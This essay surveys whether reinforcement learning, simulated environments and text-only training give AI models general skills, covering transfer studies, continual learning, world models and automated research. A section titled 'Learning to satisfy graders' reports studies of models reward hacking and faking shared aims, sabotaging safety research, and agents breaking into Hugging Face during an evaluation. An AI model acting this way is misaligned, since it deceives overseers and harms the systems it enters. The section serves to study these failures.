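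Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied what makes one environment good preparation for others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, they trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. In preliminary runs, scores in unfamiliar environments fell as training went on. Realism was not the main factor in how well training transferred. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box around a grid, prepared the model better for a simulated science laboratory than ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld's household tasks look much more like laboratory work.

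They attribute this to how much information each observation in the training environment contains and how hard the tasks are to plan. Four environments are too few to rule out other explanations, so they tested the role of information directly. They added irrelevant details to the observations and left the tasks unchanged, and transfer consistently improved. Developers may therefore get some of the benefit of an information-rich environment by adding irrelevant details to a simple one.

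The same experiments revealed a problem with preparing models in advance. The model's success rate in the laboratory stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning, so Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations. The fine-tuning protected the model's performance in environments covered by the demonstrations but lowered it in others. A developer who doesn't know where customers will use a model can't choose demonstrations that cover those environments.

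### Adding more environments

The companies respond by training in thousands of environments instead of one. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) defines an environment as a set of executable rules. By this definition, a thousand refund cases in one simulated shop share one environment, while a shop with different commands and policies is a new environment.

DeepSeek had an AI agent build such environments. The agent collects data on a subject such as travel, stores it in a database and writes functions to query it. It then invents a task, a solution and a program that checks solutions, and gradually makes the task harder. One task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou in which the price of the second night's hotel determines how much the traveller may spend on meals and sights. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a long search, but checking a finished plan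 is easy. This process produced 1,827 environments and 4,417 tasks.

To measure transfer, DeepSeek took a version of its model that had not yet had reinforcement learning and trained it on these tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments and tools were not in its training. Reinforcement learning on only code and search brought no improvement on the same benchmarks. The result supports training on varied tasks, but DeepSeek did not vary the number of environments, so the result doesn't show how much each additional one contributes. Some of the tests were also themselves simulations. In DeepSeek's main evaluation on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the model itself played the customers.

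In contrast to DeepSeek's results, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in about 120,000 coding environments also improved performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. DeepSeek lists only about 25,000 coding tasks, which could explain the difference, though the two companies also started from different models. For its finished model, Xiaomi trained separate specialist models for coding, search, tool use and mathematics instead of relying on this transfer. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' token probabilities.

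Other results also suggest that variety helps. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites a project, RLVE, that found a regular relationship between performance and the number of environments, up to 400. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B did better at mathematics after training on 20,000 synthetic programming problems of four kinds than on 25,000 real contest problems. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reports that models with 8 and 14 billion weights matched or beat 32-billion-weight models on tool-use tests after training in fully simulated environments.

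Most of these tests have clear success conditions and starting points that software can restore. They are good evidence of transfer to new rules and tools, but they provide little evidence about transfer to irreversible or ambiguous work.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests more directly whether a model can learn new rules. The games have no instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what each action does and how to win. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all the games, while leading models scored under 1%.

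In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. These models can now work out unfamiliar rules within a session while their weights stay fixed, which is a serious problem for the view that models can do only what they have practised.

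Tuning to the test could still explain part of the rise. Astra gained 30 points from a change only in the software around the model. To get the same benefit, a business would need software equally well suited to its own work. Developers can also write thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train on them. The test games would then be new instances of a familiar kind, which is the smallest of the five steps away from the training tasks. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much of this the companies did. Games from designers with no connection to ARC would be a better test of general learning.

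Even if a system got a perfect score without being tuned for the games, much of the sim-to-real gap would remain untested, because the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and mistakes in them are harmless.

### Paid work, computer use and writing

Models have also improved quickly on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. The model receives documents from a field such as mechanical engineering, social work or real estate and must produce a new one, for instance a list of likely data-entry errors in a company's purchase orders. OpenAI's original score was the share of tasks on which expert graders rated the model's document at least as good as a professional's. According to Understanding AI, the best score rose from 47.6% to over 85% in about a year.

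GDPval's results are strong evidence that models have become better at work without a single right answer. But the benchmark leaves out most of what is hard to simulate. In its tasks, someone has already found out what the client wants, collected the relevant files and written the request, and nobody has to deal with the client's reaction. Understanding AI observes that lawyers, architects and salespeople use AI, but that AI does not seem close to transforming their professions the way it is transforming programming.

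The three researchers in Patel's discussion forecast when an AI remote worker will be able to carry out a complex month-long project with colleagues. O'Neill expects this in about a year if the necessary software has good APIs, but in about two years if the agent has to operate a browser, because agents are still much worse at using computers than at working through code. Millidge said three years, because real jobs contain so many odd tasks. Schulman expects a usable version in about a year that is better at some things than others.

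Reinforcement learning can even make creative writing worse. According to Zhang, Schulman said that models trained this way keep reusing the same themes and character names. Xiaomi's figures are only loosely consistent with this. The last stage of training raised its model's scores in competition mathematics and programming, but the creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. The fall is small, and that stage combined several specialist models, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause.

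### Learning within a session and across sessions

Defenders of the companies' bet hope that a context window large enough for six months on the job will make continual learning unnecessary. Such a window would take a lot of memory, because a transformer keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for every token it has processed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes 128 kilobytes per token. If an agent reads and writes a million tokens per working day, it accumulates about 125 million in six months, and its cache fills 16 terabytes. That is a thousand times the memory needed for the model's weights, and every user would need a separate cache. Newer designs need less memory. In MiMo-V2-Flash, 39 of the 48 layers use only recent text, so only nine need a cache that keeps growing. Still, its window of about 260,000 tokens would hold only a quarter of that agent's working day.

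Models are also worse at reasoning over long contexts than at finding facts in them. Before its final stages of training, MiMo-V2-Flash found a planted fact in 256,000 tokens of text 97% of the time, but its score on hard reasoning problems fell from 37.7% with 16,000 tokens of text to 29.0% with 128,000. The score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's base model fell from 50.4% to 25.7% over the same range.

Agents now often handle a full context window by deleting earlier material. On a test of difficult web searches, more than a fifth of DeepSeek-V3.2's attempts outgrew its window. DeepSeek's best remedy was to delete all earlier search results whenever the window was 80% full, which raised the score from 51.4% to 67.6%. Summarising them instead raised it to 60.2%. An agent looking for one fact can discard its failed searches, but an agent working as an account manager would be useless if it deleted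 every earlier conversation. Agents can also keep notes in files, but any details the model doesn't write down are lost.

In the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel raises two further objections. The first is that people have no separate store that grows with everything they experience. They compress what they learn, and he thinks this helps them generalise. The second is that the present arrangement is wasteful. AI companies use between 30% and 50% of their computing power to serve users. Only this work exposes a model to what organisations need and reveals the mistakes it makes in practice, yet almost none of this experience improves the model. Even excellent in-context learning would not solve this, because the lessons from each session are lost when it ends.

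According to O'Neill, every five hours Cursor tests a version of Composer, its coding model, with updated weights on an internal benchmark and releases it only if it has improved. This works for lessons that many users share. But when developers make hundreds of small updates for a single company by training on examples, O'Neill said, the model starts to lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning preserves those abilities better because it changes the weights less, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

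Xi and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning does little damage to earlier skills. When they trained the WebShop agent further in TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5% to 86.3%, and it scored slightly higher in TextCraft than a model trained only there. But they trained agents in at most five environments in sequence, and a model that learned from every customer would have to be updated far more times than that.

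Sutton thinks forgetting is "totally curable" with an algorithm he calls continual backprop, according to Sequoia Capital. He and Javed also argue that agents need continual learning because the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every approximation of it needs constant updating. If so, more simulated practice will help agents but never fully prepare them. Millidge thinks continued training also has a limit, because a model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving and developers have to start again from a new base model. The three researchers expect companies to release new models more and more often, eventually every hour. At that pace, there would be little difference between releasing new models and continual learning.

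Paul Christiano, who co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is more confident about the outcome. In the Hinton Lectures of November 2026, he predicted much faster progress within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research, and said that billions of agents better than the best people at almost everything could soon follow. Such agents would have to learn well from real experience, because experts in politics or business acquire much of their skill that way. His forecast therefore depends on automated researchers solving the problems O'Neill described, or on in-context learning improving enough to make those problems unimportant.

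### Learning to satisfy graders

Unwanted habits can also transfer from training. A model that learns reward hacking may learn something more general than the trick that earned the reward.

For *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to share its developers' aims. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. The experiments on skills showed the same uneven transfer. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable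 in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Transfer therefore seems to depend both on which actions earned reward and on how the model interprets the cheating.

The model in that study had help in finding the tricks. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without such help. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Both their competence and their attention to the score carried over from the test to real systems.

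In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat. Some leading models cheated in less than 5% of runs, and others in more than half. Since the developers of these models all use reinforcement learning, the differences suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But a test can count only the cheating it detects, and Christiano warns that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly.

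## Language as a lossy record of the world

An agent may have read about things that its training environments left out. For example, a model that has practised only in a simulated shop has also processed millions of complaints from real customers. The fourth premise of the sceptical argument is that reading can't fill such gaps, because text is a lossy record of the world.

### What "lossy" means

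Let $W$ be some part of the world, $T$ the text that people wrote about it, and $\theta$ the weights of a model trained on that text alone. The mutual information $I(W;T)$ is the average number of bits by which the text reduces a reader's uncertainty about $W$. The world can affect the model only through the text, so

$$I(W;\theta) \le I(W;T) \le H(W)$$

where $H(W)$ is the uncertainty before any reading. The first step is the data-processing inequality. Text is lossy if $I(W;T)$ is smaller than $H(W)$.

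Suppose a day can be warm or cold, wet or dry, and windy or calm, and that all eight combinations are equally likely. Describing the day's weather then takes 3 bits. If a diary records only whether it rained, a model trained on the diary can recover at most 1 of those bits, however large the model is.

A collection of texts can preserve information that is lost in each text alone. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) argues that more text may never resolve the ambiguity, because many different states of the world produce the same words. Whether more text helps depends on what the texts mention. Suppose one text says that a stone took three seconds to fall down a 45-metre well. If the writer rounded to the nearest second, the acceleration due to gravity lies between 7.3 and 14.4 metres per second squared (ignoring air resistance). Two more texts, with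 times rounded the same way, give three seconds for a 60-metre cliff and four seconds for a 62-metre one. Together, the three texts narrow the range to between 9.8 and 10.1. The colour of the stones remains unknown because none of the texts mentions it.

Like text, eyes and cameras lose information, and LeCun considers some loss essential. His example in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) is the ideal gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature and volume while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule. The sceptical argument therefore works only if text loses information that a task needs.

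Language loses nothing for some tasks. The axioms of a mathematical theory fit on a page, and their consequences can be worked out by computation. Sutton told Patel that, for this reason, mathematics differs from the physical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of actions. Programs are similar to mathematics because the text is itself the product.

### Four kinds of loss

Patel's test case, Lyndon Johnson's 1948 Senate race, involves four different kinds of loss.

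| What text loses | Example from the campaign | What could supply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensory detail | How the mood of a crowd changed during a speech | Video and sound |
| Bodily and tacit skill | How to hold a reluctant voter's attention in person | Practice, and to some extent video |
| Facts nobody wrote down | Which local politician privately owed another a favour | Asking people, or working among them |
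| Effects of actions nobody had tried | How rural Texans would react to a candidate who arrived by helicopter, before Johnson did it | Trying it, or an accurate simulation |

The survey *World Models* (2026) states that descriptions can't capture fine spatial relationships, continuous motion or precise measurements. The claim is too strong for measurements, because a table of coordinates is also text. People could write down the exact shape of a room, but they rarely do.

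Text loses less tacit skill than it first seems to. In the 1970s, programmers built diagnostic software from rules that doctors could state, so, as Transformer points out, it lacked any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words. A language model also learns from finished work. An editor who can't explain why a sentence is clumsy may still leave behind thousands of improved sentences, from which a model can learn to edit. Text loses a tacit skill mainly when the skill's product isn't text, as in surfing or surgery. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), which defends language models, accepts this limit. It holds that language data are enough for structural knowledge, but that acting in the world also requires motor skills and a connection between those skills and words.

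Even a perfect reader can miss facts that nobody wrote down. In his Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton gives the example of what another person is thinking at this moment, which no stored or synthetic data can contain. An assistant can ask the person, but current products mostly lose the answer when the session ends.

As an example of actions nobody has tried, Javed imagines a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Books about bats would help its designers, but they don't describe how this drone's motors and microphones will behave in a cluttered room, so somebody, or the drone itself, has to find that out.

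### The octopus test

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that a system can't learn meaning from text. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually starts answering one of them in the other's place. Its small talk is convincing, but when a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to use some sticks as a weapon, the octopus can't help because it knows nothing about bears or sticks.

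The argument rests on three assumptions: the octopus observes only the form of the messages, meaning connects form to something outside language, and patterns in form can't establish that connection. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) disputes the second. It argues that reference, the link between a word and an object, doesn't determine meaning. People understand "unicorn" well enough although unicorns don't exist, because they know how the idea relates to horses, horns and legends. Also, the octopus couldn't help in the bear emergency because it lacked relevant text. A chatbot can now give sensible advice about bears, since its training text contains far more about them than two islanders' messages would.

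Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, collect evidence against the third assumption. In one experiment they describe, Schnaus and colleagues tried to match the categories of a vision model with the words of a language model without any labelled pictures. They used only the distances between items within each model. If cats are close to dogs and far from trucks in both models, for example, that helps identify which word belongs to which category. Ten categories allow about 3.6 million matchings, and a search through all of them reached accuracies of up to 100%. A more practical version correctly labelled 51.1% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, where guessing would get 10%.

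With this method, an octopus that had photographs of the island could make a good start on matching words to objects. It would still need the photographs, which would also show it things that no message had mentioned. Ramidi and Scharp add that the shared structure may exist partly because all the data come from humans on Earth.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove a narrower version of the octopus argument. Let $M$ be what a speaker means, $U$ the words, and $C$ the context, which includes the setting and the earlier conversation. Then

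$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The left side is a listener's uncertainty after hearing only the words. The last term is the part that only context can resolve. For example, Mandarin speakers often leave out pronouns. If "Have chewing gum?" means "Do you have chewing gum?" 80% of the time and "Does she have chewing gum?" the other 20%, a system that receives only those words can't be right more than 80% of the time.

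Cheng and Cotterell tested this on 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles, 20.3% of which omit the pronoun. A simple rule, using the pronoun if it is present and defaulting to "I" if it isn't, scored 85%. From their theorem they calculated a ceiling of about 94%. They then trained small networks to predict the pronoun from the internal activations of six language models with 2 to 14 billion weights, but the networks barely beat the simple rule. Three of the six models had also been trained on images, which didn't help.

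The simple rule is right for about a quarter of the missing pronouns, while the calculated limit on accuracy is about 70%. The theorem therefore doesn't explain most of the models' errors, unless the true limit is much lower. The models also received each line without the lines before it, whereas in normal use they can read the whole conversation, which often makes clear who is meant. The result shows that isolated sentences are ambiguous, but not how much a large body of text leaves out.

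### Saying and happening

In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), Browning and LeCun drew the much stronger conclusion that a model trained only on language will never come close to human intelligence. They argued that all representations compress information, and that language keeps discrete objects and abstract relations but drops irregular shapes, movement and know-how. In their view, people can fill in what a sentence omits because they already understand the world without words, and such a model lacks that understanding.

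Some of Browning and LeCun's evidence is out of date. They wrote that the models of the time could remember roughly a paragraph and could explain long division without being able to do it. Current models handle hundreds of thousands of tokens and prove theorems that mathematicians could not. Browning and LeCun are still right about what language leaves out, but that doesn't justify saying "never" about every kind of task. They conceded that the small part of human knowledge that passes through language can be about anything.

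In his interview with Patel, Sutton objected that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He argued that a learner should be surprised by unexpected events and change in response, and that language models do neither. Patel replied that a model will predict a user's response if asked, and that it often notices while working on a problem that its approach is wrong and starts again. Both are right, but about different timescales, because the model makes these corrections within a session without changing its weights.

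Sutton's contrast between what people say and what happens is also less sharp than he suggests, because people write down what happens. Accident reports and laboratory notebooks describe an action and then its result, as do the records of computer commands in pre-training text.

Text can even convey causes better than observation does. Suppose doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients. A camera in the ward would record that patients who take the drug die more often, but a reader can learn what the drug does from the report of a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets it. Alaswad and colleagues argue that models learn from text to recognise patterns rather than to predict the effects of interventions, but they acknowledge that a world model trained on passive observation can also mistake a correlation for a cause.

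People report experiments selectively, which makes the written record less reliable. If a hundred laboratories try a method that works 5% of the time and only the successful ones publish, the literature will contain about five successes and no failures. A model trained on that literature would greatly overestimate how often the method works, an error that an agent could soon correct by trying the method itself.

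Patel also defended learning from other people with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps that nobody could work out by reasoning, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying a small addition to basic trial-and-error learning. The example shows that people can pass on a great deal of skill through imitation, but it is weaker support for learning from text, because young hunters learn by watching and taking part.

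LeCun now emphasizes action. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said in April that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that language systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world." The first claim is doubtful for work on a computer. *World Models* describes WebDreamer, which applies SimuRA's method to websites by simulating each action before taking it. WebDreamer did substantially better than agents that only react, though its predictions became less accurate the further ahead it looked. LeCun's claim about the physical world is more convincing, because text leaves out much of the information a robot needs.

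### Does general intelligence need a body?

In The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), Benjamin Spiegel argues that general intelligence must include tasks such as repairing a car, untying a knot and preparing food. A system can't solve these by manipulating symbols, which he thinks is all language models do. By this definition, a system that can't do physical work isn't general. But the definition leaves open whether a system needs physical understanding to run a company's accounts or advise a candidate, and the companies' bet depends on those jobs in the near term.

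Spiegel's other argument would apply to office work too. He thinks language models have memorised very abstract rules about words rather than learned about the world. People know that "The fridge is in the apple" is absurd because fridges are bigger than apples. A model that had never seen either could reject the sentence using a rule of grammar that allows apples in fridges but not fridges in apples. More generally, he argues that if there is an easier way to predict the next token than learning a world model, training will probably find it.

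But learning a world model is sometimes easier than memorising. With 50,000 nouns there are about 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and a separate rule for each would take an enormous amount of storage. Storing one approximate size per noun takes 50,000 numbers and covers most of the same cases. Most of the pairs also never occur in any text, so a model could not memorise them, but a model that had learned sizes could still compare the two nouns. Experiments are needed to determine whether training finds the compact solution.

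### What networks recover from sequences

The best-known experiment supporting world models used the board game Othello. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. According to Transformer, the network represented the board internally and used this representation to play. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something similar in ordinary language models. A linear formula could estimate where a named place is and when a named event happened from the activations of Llama 2 models.

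Later checks complicated the Othello result. *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports that researchers find "bags of heuristics" in such networks, meaning many separate rules of thumb that may contradict each other. Spiegel gives the example of a rule in the Othello network that B4 is empty if the move B4 does not appear before A4 in the list, which isn't true in every game. He also notes that a list of Othello moves completely determines the board, whereas a verbal description of a kitchen doesn't determine the kitchen.

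*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Vafa and colleagues, reported the best-known negative result. The researchers trained networks with the GPT-2 architecture on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks gave nearly perfect directions between any two points, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from those directions looked little like Manhattan. According to Quanta Magazine, performance collapsed when the researchers blocked a random 1% of the streets, which a driver with a coherent map could easily have avoided.

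Two later papers changed the interpretation. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi task with a network of 48 layers instead of 12. The extra depth improved performance substantially, while making the layers wider had almost no effect. A deeper network can perform more sequential steps, which helps it track the taxi's position. *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026) examined the taxi model's internal representations and found that they accurately capture the intersections and the streets between them. A map reconstructed from the model's directions can look incoherent either because the model's internal map is wrong or because the model loses track of the taxi's position on a correct map.

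The new result also shows that lossy data did not cause the failure. The network recovered the map of Manhattan, and the rides were its only source of information about Manhattan, so by the data-processing inequality the rides must have contained the map. The network just didn't use the map reliably.

Planetary orbits are a harder test because the network has to find a law, not just a layout. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets, which it did very accurately. They then gave it a small amount of data on a related task, predicting forces, and examined how it extrapolated. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should extrapolate according to his law of gravitation, but the formula they found to fit this model's predictions was nonsensical. Models that did better on tests of this kind also did better when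 fine-tuned on new tasks that depended on the same underlying rules.

Here too, the data contained what the model missed, since Newton worked out gravitation from similar observations. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the failure persisted even with 20 billion tokens of training data. A physics textbook gives the law in one sentence. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) argues more generally that language records a small but important fraction of people's world models, the part worth sharing. For gravitation, the written record is therefore a better source to learn from than the raw observations were.

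Alaswad and colleagues' own experiment has the same feature. They invented a game called FLUX, wrote its rules in ordinary language, and had language models play it. The models won about 11% of games, making invalid moves and losing track of the state. Reinforcement-learning agents that trained in a simulator, with direct access to the game's state, won about 79%. But Alaswad and colleagues built the simulator from the written rules, so the text had lost nothing that a player needed. The agents had also practised the game, which makes the comparison unfair to the language models. A language model could instead write such a simulator and then plan with it. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) recommends a related approach that combines language with probabilistic programs, which describe how uncertain events unfold.

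The strongest evidence that text itself omits something concerns the senses. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rate thousands of words on aspects such as how pleasant a thing is, how strongly people experience it by smell, or how much they use their hands with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on aspects unrelated to the body, less close on the senses, and least close on movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on aspects related to vision. Browning and LeCun would expect this pattern. But rating how much a flower involves the sense of smell is very different from doing a job, so the study can't show how much the missing detail matters in practice.

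### Learning from video

LeCun wants AI systems to learn from video and other sensory data, but he thinks predicting every pixel is a mistake. A language model can assign a probability to each of 100,000 possible next tokens, but a grey image of only 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about $10^{9864}$ possible versions, so no network can list their probabilities. Also, if a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, a network trained to minimise its average error does best by predicting a blurred picture with a faint ball on each side.

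LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) makes predictions about a summary of the image. An encoder $E$ turns each video frame $x_t$ into a list of numbers, and a predictor $P$ estimates the next list, given an action $a_t$ if there is one. In simplified form, training reduces the error

$$\lVert P(E(x_t), a_t) - E(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The encoder can lower this error by leaving out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. It could also produce the same numbers for every frame, which would make the error zero and the encoder useless. LeCun calls this collapse, and preventing it is the main difficulty. A subtler risk is that the encoder may leave out a detail that is unpredictable but important. A driver can't predict whether a child will run into the road but has to notice when one does.

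Other developers do generate images, by training a network to produce samples instead of listing probabilities. Google's Genie 3 turns a written prompt into a realistic scene that an agent can explore. According to Transformer's 2026 overview, the scenes last only a few minutes and allow little more than walking and jumping. World Labs, a competitor, admitted that its generated cities look perfect from above but fail when someone drives through them. These systems reproduce sensory detail very well, so their failures show that detail isn't enough for a good model of how things behave.

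The most relevant result for robots is still Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then from 62 hours of robot recordings that show what happens when an arm moves in a certain way. It could then plan how robot arms should pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories not included in its training data, and Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80%. So a model trained on enough video needs little robot data, at least for simple movements on a table. But preparing a meal takes dozens of such movements, and at 80% per movement, a robot that could not correct its mistakes would complete ten in a row about 11% of the time.

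Investors have put large sums into these approaches in 2026. World Labs and LeCun's AMI Labs each raised about a billion dollars, as did Ineffable Intelligence, whose founder David Silver wants agents to learn from experience alone, without human data. The head of Odyssey, another company in the field, compared current world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. World models also lack data, because first-person video of ordinary tasks is much rarer than text. Some start-ups pay people to wear head-mounted cameras while they cook and do laundry.

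LeCun told his audience at Brown that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they are on a good path to human-level intelligence.

### Why more senses would not fix model-free learning

A collection of video $V$ adds $I(W;V \mid T)$ bits about the world to what text already provides. This can be a lot for the shape of a room and nothing for a promise that nobody filmed. Video rarely shows how hard a hand is gripping, and it never shows what would have happened if the person had acted differently. It therefore reduces the first two losses in the table but helps much less with unwritten facts and untried actions.

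Video also doesn't change how model-free reinforcement learning uses an attempt. Suppose a robot is learning to pour tea and gets a reward of 1 if the tea ends up in the cup. On one attempt, it misses by two centimetres to the left. The camera records millions of bits, including exactly where the tea went, but the reward is 0 and would be the same with more cameras. A method like GRPO then lowers the probability of everything the robot did, including the parts it did well.

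Experience with self-driving cars suggests that learning can take a great deal of practice even with excellent sensors. Transformer reports that Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, while a learner in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised practice for a licence. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's real driving alone comes to about 6.7 million hours, or more than 130,000 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a teenager has already spent years watching the world move, and Waymo's total includes the driving its cars did after they had become good at it. Still, cameras and laser scanners clearly haven't given the system a person's ability to learn to drive from 50 hours of practice.

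The robot could learn much more from the spilled tea if training also made it predict where the tea would go. It would compare its prediction with the video, correct its model of how tea pours at that wrist angle, and aim further to the right on the next attempt. The gain comes from predicting consequences, which also works with text. Developers could train a coding agent to predict the output of each command before running it, and the agent would learn from every error message.

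## The argument that automated research will remove the limits

Somebody has to invent, build and test changes to training such as this one. Patel expects AI systems to do that work before long, and to remove the other limits in the same way. His argument of November 2026 rests on four premises:

- AI research has good checkable measures of progress.
- AI becomes excellent at work that has such measures, as it has in mathematics.
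- Improvements that researchers find with those measures are general.
- A system with the narrow skill of doing AI research can therefore produce systems with broad competence.

The argument is that AI research is itself a checkable task, and a system that excels at it could design successors that learn law and politics properly. This would work even if practice on code doesn't make a model good at either subject. Patel calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that still does practically everything better than GPT-3 did. He expects systems that are disproportionately good at machine-learning research to make as much progress in a single year as was made between those two models.

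### Measures of progress

Held-out loss is the best-established measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, defends it in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he reports it as log-perplexity. This is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. On OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's models began to produce major mathematical results at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose only from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that made the mathematical breakthroughs. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

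Held-out loss also misses a great deal. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, gives figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in reply to Pachocki. The figures compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
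| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, but o3 is far more capable because of reinforcement learning, which leaves the base model's loss unchanged. An automated researcher told to minimise loss would have had no reason to invent reasoning models, the most important advance of those years. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Ord suspects that some of the graph's shape is an artefact, but Pachocki himself lists the failure to capture reasoning as a weakness of the measure.

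Patel suggests other measures that don't depend on how a model was trained. Evaluators could measure how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, count the open mathematical problems it solves, or test whether a system trained only on text up to 1700 can work out general relativity. The game test is the most useful because it measures sample efficiency directly, but it becomes less informative as developers train on similar games, as they may have done with ARC-AGI-3. The relativity test loses its value even faster, because a team that adjusts its method until the model finds the theory has put some of its own knowledge of the answer into the method.

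Cindy Wu objected that defining a measure nobody can game is most of the work. She is right about competence in a job, since nobody has a formula for good political advice. But Patel's argument depends mainly on measures of the ability to learn, which are easier to define. An evaluator can take material the system hasn't seen, from any subject with known answers, and count how many examples the system needs to reach a given score. Somebody must keep producing fresh material, but that is much less work than defining success in every profession.

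The measures are weaker for reinforcement learning, the stage whose limits matter most here. Eugene Vinitsky, a reinforcement-learning researcher, objected in August 2026 that the field lacks a way to rank its algorithms. The S-shaped curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted show how a ranking can change with the compute budget. Suppose two methods start at a pass rate of 0.20, both with steepness 2. The first has a ceiling of 0.52 and makes half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.61 and takes 3,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. After 1,000 hours the first leads by 0.36 to 0.24, and after 10,000 the second leads by 0.58 to 0.52. A researcher who compares them only on small budgets would discard the one that does better on large budgets. The ranking can also depend on the base model and the subject, as it did when GRPO helped Qwen mostly in mathematics and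 Llama mostly in pharmacy.

AI research can be checked with several imperfect measures, the best of which covers pre-training. An automated researcher could make a lot of progress with these, but it would still need a person or another system to notice when the measures no longer reflect what matters.

### Cheap proofs and expensive training runs

Mathematics is Patel's main evidence that AI becomes excellent wherever results are checkable. He accepts Ord's point that models can prove theorems but haven't yet shown they can find deep new questions. But he thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value a new concept such as group theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies want a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not a theory explains it. Patel therefore argues that testing thousands of plausible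 tweaks would be enormously valuable in machine learning, even though it would have limited value in mathematics.

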